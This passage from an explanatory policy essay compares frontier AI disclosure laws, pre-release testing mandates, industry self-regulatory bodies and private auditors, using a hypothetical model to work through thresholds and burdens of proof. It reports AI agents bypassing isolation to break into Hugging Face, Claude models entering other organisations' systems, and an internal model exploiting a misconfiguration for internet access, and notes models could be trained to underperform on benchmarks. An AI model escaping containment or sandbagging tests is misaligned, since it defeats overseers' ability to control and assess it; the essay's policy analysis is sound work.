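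The duty to comply may encourage companies to make vague promises. A company that promises to have two outside teams test every model can be fined if it skips a test, while a rival that promised only "appropriate" testing can skip both without risking a fine. Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under both laws, a company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons.

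Defenders of disclosure can reply that publicity puts pressure on companies even when the law sets no minimum. Pollution reporting provides some evidence for this. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish how many pounds of listed toxic chemicals they release. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade, although part of the drop came from changes in how factories counted. Neighbours and investors could easily compare factories because they all reported in pounds. AI frameworks have no common unit, and each company picks its own thresholds, so readers need something like Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria to compare them.

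Public plans still make such comparisons possible, and the ban on false statements gives readers some reason to believe the plans. A legislature could also set minimum requirements, such as a fixed list of dangers to test for, or require an outside audit, as Illinois has done. But the more a law specifies, the more the state has to know, so the complexity argument has more force against stronger disclosure laws.

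### What the laws have produced so far

The public cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported under California's SB 53, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state must start publishing yearly summaries in January 2027, with the companies' names removed. New York's law has not yet taken effect, so it has produced no reports or penalties.

The best-known incident of 2026 shows how unclear the reporting duty is. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Deutscher, OpenAI later disclosed that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. If nobody was injured and the damage was below $1 billion, only the rule on deception could have required a report. The test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for tests designed to provoke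 deception may not apply. But getting past a barrier doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone, and lawyers could dispute whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI made the incident public anyway. Mascellino reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments, including four in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. The public has learned more from these disclosures than from California's confidential reports. But the companies chose what to include, and the owners of the affected systems might have revealed the incidents if the companies had not.

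The legal consequences have come mainly through the courts. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit relies on California's computer-crime law and cites SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Private citizens can't collect SB 53's penalties, but they can evidently use the law to support other claims. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had also sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public by building AI without safeguards.

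Congress could still override both laws. Members of both parties released a draft bill in June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A federal law that overrode the state laws without setting such a rule would again let companies decide whether to report incidents.

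## How would mandatory testing before release work?

Under a disclosure law, a company may release any model as long as it publishes a plan and follows it. An evaluation mandate adds a legal duty to have the model tested, usually before release. Most versions also let a government stop a release when the results are bad. These versions need officials who can act on technical evidence, and people who argue that AI is too complex to regulate say governments lack such officials.

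The best-known proposal, which borrows from aviation, comes from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified outsiders test frontier models and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of any that pose unacceptable risks. Amodei favoured disclosure laws in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He now thinks the risks are "clearly here", citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview as the main example.

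Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published more detailed rules in its *Advanced AI Framework*. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would give the government less power than the essay proposes. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, describes the SAFE AI Act, a House bill. Its sponsors released draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Mark Kelly's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would sort models into hazard levels. All of these are proposals, while the European Union's AI Act is already law.

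To see how they differ, suppose a company called Alder has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell access to it.

### Does the law cover the model?

Most of these laws and proposals start with a compute threshold. Heron has 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Alder trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Engineers estimate the computation with a rule of thumb:

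operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. For Heron, that gives

6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so it covers Heron. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't cover Heron because they start at 10^26. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wouldn't cover it either. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, that bill also uses 10^26 and would have the Energy Department test models above that threshold, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who don't comply.

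When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the threshold of 10^26 training operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Its 2026 framework sets the threshold at 10^25 and covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The size test would exempt some capable models. Training Heron would take about 12.5 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $25 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Anthropic's framework would exempt that start-up however dangerous its model was, but the AI Act would not. Alder earns $2 billion a year from AI, so both cover it.

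### What a compute threshold misses

Training computation is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If Heron used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold, although it would probably be more capable than a model with only 20 billion parameters in total.

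Training methods also improve. If developers needed half as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a model as good as Heron could be trained with 9 × 10^24 operations a year later and would not have to be tested. A small model can gain abilities through distillation, and any model can become more capable after training if its developer gives it new tools or more time to reason.

The threshold also covers harmless models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, and few people would call most of them dangerous today.

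Compute is still a useful trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins and a regulator can check it without running the model. A threshold based on abilities would track danger more closely, and Anthropic suggests that one may eventually make sense, but somebody would have to test each model to see whether it crossed the threshold. One solution could be to give every fairly large model a short, cheap screening test and fully test those that do well on dangerous tasks.

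The AI Act allows exceptions to its threshold in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has comparable abilities or impact, and Alder can argue that Heron poses no systemic risk despite being above it, though the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission therefore has to make the case for an exception when a model is below the threshold, and the developer has to make it when the model is above.

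### How testers get access

Under the AI Act, Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of Heron crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice should normally arrive before the model is finished. Anthropic's framework does not require this notice, so an agency might first hear of Heron when Alder published its test results. Kelly's plan would not need one, because federal examiners would already be working inside the company.

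Testers need more than ordinary access to a model. Anthropic's proposal would give an independent evaluator the developer's most capable models, its unredacted safety reports and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. It could not reveal confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to criticise. Kelly's proposal would give examiners full access to facilities as well as models.

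This access creates a security risk, because an evaluator may receive a version of Heron without its safeguards, which a thief could use immediately. Anthropic's framework would therefore require evaluators to protect such versions in proportion to the harm a leak could cause.

### What the testers look for

Amodei would limit the tests to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. For each danger, testers need to measure what Heron can do and how well its safeguards work.

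The testers switch off the safeguards to measure what Heron can do. They might ask it to break into a simulated company network, or compare novices who plan a biology experiment with its help to novices who have only a search engine. Then they switch the safeguards back on and try to get the same help by disguising their requests. A model with dangerous abilities could pass if its safeguards were strong enough, but only while Alder could keep them in place.

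Suppose Heron breaks into the simulated network, and its safeguards block all but the simplest hacking requests. That result is clear enough to act on. On biology, the novices with Heron do slightly better than the others, but the groups are so small that the difference could be luck, so the result is too unclear to act on.

Kelly's hazard levels would turn such results into requirements. American laboratories already handle microbes this way. The most dangerous, such as Ebola, require the highest of four biosafety levels, with sealed suits and filtered air. Under Kelly's plan, several federal agencies would have six months to publish levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. Developers would know the consequences of a result in advance. Microbiologists can assign a virus to a level because they know how it spreads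 and how often it kills, but evaluation science gives AI examiners much less information on which to base a level.

### Who can stop the release

| Plan | Who tests | When the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can also test | When the Commission finds it necessary; no approval before release |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The developer and an independent evaluator | After one of four listed violations, possibly only through a court |
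| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Evaluators, who need no licence | After showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 outline | The developer, with an outside check | When a model poses a "serious and immediate danger" |
| Kelly's framework | Federal examiners inside the company | Not specified |

Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests that Heron would need a certificate before release, as an airliner does before it carries passengers. Under Anthropic's framework, Alder would have to test Heron, publish the results when it released the model, and regularly engage an evaluator, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval. Anthropic also offers several ways to "block or deter" unsafe models without choosing between them.

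In one version, an agency could act if Alder had not completed the required reports or evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine Alder, stop it from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

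An optional limit would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect Alder from an official with a grudge, a reasonable concern after the secretive restrictions of June 2026. But it would also prevent the government from acting if intelligence agencies knew of a danger that a properly conducted evaluation had missed.

The October bill is narrower still. The Next Web reported that month that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* gives the size of the catastrophe as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. California's law uses nearly the same figures. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused the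 company of dictating acceptable body counts. That criticism is partly misplaced, since officials could act before the harm happened if they showed that it threatened.

The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. If Heron could help a novice make a biological weapon over the course of a year, the danger would be grave, but no court could say that an attack was about to happen. The June framework let the government act before a court had ruled if the danger was imminent, whereas the October bill allowed it to block a model only if the danger was imminent.

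The European Commission has broader powers. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can order a model off the market, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

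The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

### When the tests are inconclusive

Heron's biology results don't establish whether it is safe or dangerous. Its release then depends on whether the developer must prove it is safe or the regulator must prove it is dangerous.

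Suppose the law requires that expert attempts to get around Heron's biology safeguards succeed less than 1 time in 1,000. Testers have time for 1,000 attempts, all of which fail. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If Alder has to prove that Heron meets the standard, these results aren't enough, and the model stays off the market until testers have made about 3,000 attempts without a success. If the government has to prove that Heron falls short, the same results give it no successful attack to show a judge, and Alder can release the model.

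Either rule leads to mistakes. Imagine that 100 models go through testing and that 10 of them are dangerous. The tests expose six of the dangerous models and clear 60 of the 90 safe ones, which leaves four dangerous models and 30 safe ones in doubt. A regulator that blocks every doubtful model wrongly blocks 30. A regulator that releases them all wrongly clears four. Blocking is the better policy if

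4 × average harm from releasing a dangerous model > 30 × cost of blocking a safe one

If blocking a safe model costs $100 million, the break-even harm is $750 million. That is below California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, but many dangerous models would never cause one. If only one in ten did, and each catastrophe cost $1 billion, the average harm per dangerous model would be $100 million, and releasing the doubtful models would cost less than blocking them. If a catastrophe could kill thousands of people, blocking the models would be better even if catastrophes were much rarer.

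A regulator can reduce the downsides of blocking a model by restricting it instead of banning it. Alder might sell Heron to vetted companies while the biology tests continued, or release a version that refused all advanced biology questions. The regulator could also require more proof of safety where the danger is greater. Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. That is a reason to make developers prove more about biological risks.

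The plans differ sharply on what should happen when a model's safety is in doubt. In aviation and medicine, the burden of proof falls on the company, and Amodei's essay suggests a similar approach in saying that models should "meet high standards of safety". Under Anthropic's framework, Alder would have to show that a proper evaluation had taken place, but an inconclusive result would not be a violation. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a stricter default in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would keep a covered model out of commerce until its developer met the bill's requirements.

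Under OpenAI's June 2026 plan, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's (2026) critique for the Institute for Security and Technology. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through without completing their evaluations, and anyone who wanted weaker oversight could get it by cutting the agency's budget.

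### Appeals

If the government blocks Heron, Alder will want a judge to review the decision. Senate negotiators considered allowing this in September. Their draft would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and let companies challenge a block in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government would hold.

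The timing of an appeal also matters. If Heron stays off the market during a year of litigation, Alder may win the case after newer models have made Heron worthless. If Alder can sell Heron in the meantime and Heron is dangerous, it may cause harm before the court rules. As a compromise for imminent risks, Anthropic's framework suggests that the government could restrict a model immediately, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

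The framework would also require the agency to apply the same standard to models with equivalent abilities. If a rival's model broke into the same simulated network and stayed on sale, Alder could cite that against the agency.

### Monitoring after the release

Suppose Alder strengthens Heron's safeguards and releases the model. Users will soon try things no tester thought of, and Alder will keep changing the model. Anthropic's framework would require a new public report when a developer releases a model that is materially more capable in one of the four areas or has materially weaker safeguards. It would also require a broader report on risks every six months.

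Developers would have 15 days to report serious incidents. Theft of a covered model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, which would fill a gap in the California and New York laws. Bureau of AI's article *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* says a revised House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further by adding civil penalties for near misses. Penalties may discourage companies from admitting near misses. Aviation's confidential reporting system works partly because pilots who report an honest mistake get some protection from punishment.

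Some members of Congress also want a way to switch off a model that turns out to be dangerous. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, adds that the government could restrict a model instead. Such a law would complement testing by letting a regulator correct the mistake if it had wrongly cleared a model. Bureau of AI points out that a shutdown order is useful only if the company has tested the procedure and knows which other systems depend on the model. A hospital that relied on Heron, for example, would need a replacement ready.

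### Nobody has defined "safe enough"

A mandate needs a standard, and most of these plans don't contain one. Anthropic's framework refers to "significant" risk, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors refer to "serious and immediate danger". An examiner couldn't tell from either phrase how many successful attacks on Heron's safeguards would be too many. Khan makes the same complaint about "severe risk" in OpenAI's plan, and notes that American officials still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report them.

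Amodei gives a reason to be wary of precise rules too. Anthropic found with its own safety policy that if it fixed the requirements in advance, the ones that mattered little could take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A legislature would struggle to update a law as quickly as a company can rewrite its policy. Amodei uses this to argue against legislating in 2024, but it also applies to any list drawn up in 2026.

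Congress could name the dangers in the statute and leave the test standards to an agency. Public consultation would slow every revision of the standards, but Khan thinks it would also make them harder for the companies to shape in private.

Governments could also require testing before anyone has agreed on a pass mark. The stated purpose of the testing programme in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is to give Congress the data it needs for later decisions. After testing 20 models in the same way, examiners would at least know which results were unusual. But until there was a pass mark, the government would have weak grounds for blocking a model's release.

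The order of these steps matters if a federal law also overrides state laws. Khan warns that Congress could cancel state rules the day the law passes, years before the federal tests are ready. Under Anthropic's framework, Congress should not override state law unless it creates a federal system at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. The SAFE AI Act would let states go further than the federal rules. The October bill would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic later said the wording was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

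### Delay and cost

Suppose Heron would bring in $1.2 billion a year. A month of testing would then postpone $100 million of revenue. Alder would lose some of that for good if customers signed with a rival, though less if the rival had to wait too. Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new AI rules, calls short delays for safety testing "a reasonable compromise" in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*.

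The length of the delay depends largely on what counts as a new model. Khan puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. If each submitted one new version a month and a team of examiners needed a month per test, five teams could keep up. If each submitted every weekly update, the government would need about 22 teams to keep the queue from growing. Testing only versions that are materially more capable or less protected, as with Anthropic's public reports, would keep the workload manageable. But developers would then have an incentive to call every change minor, so examiners would have to check some updates themselves.

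The cost of testing is harder for a new company to bear than for an established one. Khan describes audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. Anthropic's size threshold would spare most start-ups this cost. Government-funded tests could also spare them the cost, without exempting any models.

### Models that only the company uses

A test before release comes too late if a model is already dangerous when the company uses it internally. Alder's engineers might use Heron for months to write code and run experiments before any customer saw it. In September 2026, according to Lorica, an internal OpenAI model exploited a mistake in a network's settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards.

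That month the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, asking for models to be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). Anthropic's framework covers internal models only in part. A developer would have to discuss in its reports any internal models that were substantially riskier than its public ones, but the agency's main remedies apply to deployed models. The AI Act's duties generally apply once a company places a model on the European market, and lawyers can argue about how far they apply before then. Kelly's examiners would be best placed to check internal models, because they would review safeguards while the company was still building the model.

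A mandate could require testing before a model's first substantial internal use instead of before its release. Lorica finds it practical in principle to evaluate a model before a laboratory uses it to develop a successor, but asks who would set the criteria. Lorica is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model in its own research, since public use may reveal little about the risks of giving the model access to a laboratory's training systems.

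Stricter proposals would pause or ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. California's government recommended in November that the state have the power to cap it. A ban would be hard to define. Lorica asks whether it would cover a coding program that improves part of a training system, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Amodei says that AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, so a broad ban would outlaw much of what they do today, while a narrow one might miss the step that mattered. Regulators could more easily require human approval for particular actions, such as starting a large training run.

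### Open-weight models

If Alder published Heron's weights, nobody could recall the copies, so a regulator would have to get the decision right the first time. Since users could remove the safeguards, the testers should examine Heron without them, and again after training it further on dangerous material, as an attacker might. A model could fail these tests even if it had passed the ones for a service run on Alder's computers.

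The reason for treating open-weight models more strictly is that their developers can't correct a mistake after release, though those developers may call this unfair. The same reason strengthens the case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. Wrongly blocking an open model also does harm, because outside researchers lose the chance to study it and small companies lose a cheap alternative to the largest suppliers. The AI Act takes a middle position, exempting open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

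A domestic mandate would not cover models that foreign developers give away online, but tests of closed models would show defenders what to prepare for.

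## Should a public agency, an industry body or private auditors do the testing?

A public agency such as CAISI could run the tests that an evaluation mandate requires. So could a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency's supervision. A third option is independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that government licenses or designates to check whether AI companies meet set standards or outcomes.

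People who think governments know too little about AI tend to prefer an industry body or private auditors, because they can pay more and move faster than a public agency. But testers also have to be free to report bad news, and that depends largely on who pays them and who can dismiss them.

| | Public agency | Industry body under an agency | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or companies through fees set by law | Member companies, through compulsory fees | The company under audit |
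| Who sets the standard | The legislature and the agency | The body drafts rules; the agency approves or changes them | Government sets the goal; auditors choose the method |
| What gives testers access | A statute | The conditions of membership | A contract, sometimes backed by a statute |
| Who can block a release | The agency, if the law allows it | The body, subject to appeal | The auditor, but only if the law requires its approval |
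| Who can dismiss the tester | The president can fire the agency's head | The body's own board | The company, by hiring another auditor |

These are the usual arrangements, and a legislature can change any of them.

### How FINRA polices brokers

Most plans for an industry body copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that regulates American stockbrokers. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, and in 1938 it passed a law that let brokers police themselves under the SEC's supervision. FINRA and its predecessors have existed since 1939 (FINRA 2023). It has more than 3,300 member firms, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and brokers must join to trade securities for the public.

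*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how FINRA makes and enforces rules. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA drafts a rule and submits it to the SEC. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. They can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

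The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules and take brokers to court itself. Congress gave it much of this power in 1975 in response to gaps in the industry's policing of itself (Cato Institute, 2026). The government therefore now plays a large part in the self-regulation of American finance.

### Hassabis's plan for an AI standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI on July 14, 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money so the body could afford leading experts and enough computing power for large-scale tests. He said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that independent members would hold most board seats and that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

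The body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, wherever it was developed and whether or not its weights were public. Like any threshold based on abilities, this would catch small but capable models. However, a developer could avoid the rules by training a model to score badly.

Review would be voluntary at first. Companies would share a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Companies would help design the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so developers couldn't tailor their models to them.

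Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were effective and robust, or by when. The tests might not meet that standard for years, so the voluntary stage could last as long as the companies liked. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as saying "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Congress could provide one by making review mandatory on a fixed date unless it voted for a delay.

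Congress would have to pass a law in any case to make the tests binding. The slowdown would probably need legislation too, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law.

The plan was popular with the people it would regulate. According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had opposed even voluntary government review in May, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported within a week that the Trump administration was considering such a regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which would put the new body under the SEC. The plan was still a proposal in early December.

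### FINRA's record

FINRA's critics say it goes easy on its members. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to obey the rules. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year it had the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases, so it has a commercial interest in disputes with brokers, but it used public records that anybody can check.

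Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has criticized FINRA for years. InvestmentNews covered an earlier complaint in *Better Markets blasts Finra's proposal to strengthen supervision of high-risk brokers* (2018). In 2026 the group warned against copying FINRA for AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that it found "little evidence" that FINRA can police brokers adequately even with the SEC overseeing it, and concluded that an AI version without such an agency would be even weaker.

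In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), former Treasury official Graham Steele accepts that an industry body could do part of the job, but only under public regulation. Steele also worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that the public part matters because FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, as well as its own rules. No comparable body of federal law exists for frontier AI, so an AI version of FINRA would start out enforcing standards that its own members had helped to write. If it were lenient, nobody could accuse it of failing to enforce the law.

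This objection is very damaging to a voluntary body, but less so to one that Congress creates, with duties to enforce and an agency that can step in. Some of FINRA's critics want to improve it rather than abolish it. PIABA's *Only Legislative Action Will Fix FINRA's Systematic Problems* (2026), from a group of lawyers who represent investors, says FINRA has failed to protect investors but is "worth fixing".

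*Reforming FINRA*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation (Burton 2017), makes a different complaint. It describes FINRA as "largely unaccountable to the industry or to the public" and says that people lack the legal protections against it that they normally have against a regulator. If Burton is right, a private body can escape control by both the industry and the public, and replacing industry members of its board with independent ones would solve only part of the problem.

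The Constitution also bars Congress from giving government power to a private group unless a public agency stays in control, a rule lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine. Morgan raises this objection for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free enterprise, in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026). Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a law professor's paper on the same question.

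In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If courts treated an AI industry body the same way, the body might need a government official's approval before it could shut a company out of the market. That would remove some of the speed that makes this option attractive.

### Can an industry body be independent?

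Even with compulsory membership, the industry can influence FINRA through its board and its fees. An AI body would be more exposed to this influence because it would have perhaps a dozen members. The average FINRA member provides about 0.03% of the membership's fees, and the average member of a 12-company body would provide about 8%. While membership was voluntary, a company could threaten to withdraw that money. But a small membership would also be easier to supervise. Thomas points out that the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas a supervisor could watch every frontier company closely.

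Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, the former officials and policy researcher who want to certify companies' practices, list five questions that a FINRA for AI would have to settle. One is how to measure safety at all. The others are about the institution itself:

- **Independence:** FINRA's public board members outnumber its industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.
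- **National security:** A body with early access to every company's models would be a major target for spies, and its own findings could help an attacker.
- **Legitimacy:** Allied governments may not trust an American body that American companies pay for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access and talent:** Companies now grant access one release at a time, and they employ most of the people who can test frontier models well.

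Their main remedy is to separate three jobs that Hassabis would give to one body. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, so that testers' results could be compared. Public-interest institutions would run the tests, with a national security organisation such as RAND alongside a civil liberties group.

Each company would also have to commit to providing both money and access for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not keep paying while quietly withdrawing its models. A small group with security clearances would use secret intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. The body would decide in advance which results to publish, which to give only to the company and which to classify.

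These are sensible safeguards, though money from outside the industry may be hard to find. Taxpayers are the obvious source, but the funding would then depend again on the politics of agency budgets. Foundations are another source, though some of the largest donors to AI safety work were early investors in Anthropic.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a different way to weaken the companies' financial influence. A fee on businesses that provide computing power would fund the body. Those businesses would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI, so no single developer could threaten to stop paying. The law would set upper and lower limits on the fee.

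Thomas would also have the industry elect its board members jointly instead of giving each company a seat, and have independent members outnumber them by two or three. Only the board could remove a member, which would protect testers from a president who wanted to punish or favour a company. An agency can no longer offer that protection, because the Supreme Court lets presidents fire most agency heads.

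The design's rule for adding independent members seems unwise. A candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry members as well as a majority of the independent ones. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, but the rule would let AI companies veto candidates they expected to be strict.

An industry body would also have little reason to keep improving its rules once it had met the legal minimum. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency ask the body for a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. This works only if the agency knows enough to recognise a weak rule and write a better one. An industry body reduces the number of experts that government needs, but government would still need some to supervise it.

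### How regulatory markets would work

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who was also working with OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed creating a market in regulation. They accept much of the complexity argument, agreeing that legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn what the public wants into legal requirements. But they don't conclude that companies should regulate themselves. They argue that how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation is a question of values, and that voters should be able to hold somebody responsible for the answer.

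Their solution separates the goal from the method. Suppose a government wants to stop software that screens job applicants from discriminating unfairly.

1. The government defines the outcome it wants, such as a limit on unjustified differences between groups of applicants.
2. Private firms apply for licences to act as regulators, and each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every employer that uses such software must buy the services of a licensed regulator.
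4. The regulators compete for customers, while the government checks their results and sets rules to keep them honest.

A private regulator could write rules, inspect its customers and penalise them, and it could also invent new tools. Hadfield and Clark imagine one that requires banks to let it take regular automated samples of their transactions and test how well their AI systems perform. They expect competition to produce better tools than a government would build. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each.

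The plan depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. It can do that for common harms. If the limit on fraudulent payments is 1 in 1,000, inspectors can learn a great deal by checking a few thousand payments. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a government will tolerate no more than one AI-assisted mass attack in a century, and the licensed regulators allow a risk ten times as high, or one per decade on average. The chance that ten years would still pass without an attack is

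e^(−1) ≈ 37%

A decade without incident would therefore prove very little about the regulators. The government would have to judge them by test results instead, which requires much of the technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark say it lacks. Thomas similarly argues that officials would have to run their own tests to find out whether the auditors' tests were any good.

Regulatory markets are therefore better suited to ordinary uses of AI, where harms are frequent and thousands of businesses need a regulator, than to the most serious risks of frontier models. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the approach will not work everywhere.

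### Audit laws in the states and Congress

Lawmakers have adopted the idea of private auditors but left out most of the market for their services. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that outsiders verify companies' safety claims, because publishing the claims does not prove them. It also called for legal protection for independent researchers, since a company's terms of service can deter them from testing its models. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any.

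Three states went further in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI models*. The group advised lawmakers on some of these measures, so it is not neutral about them.

| State | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
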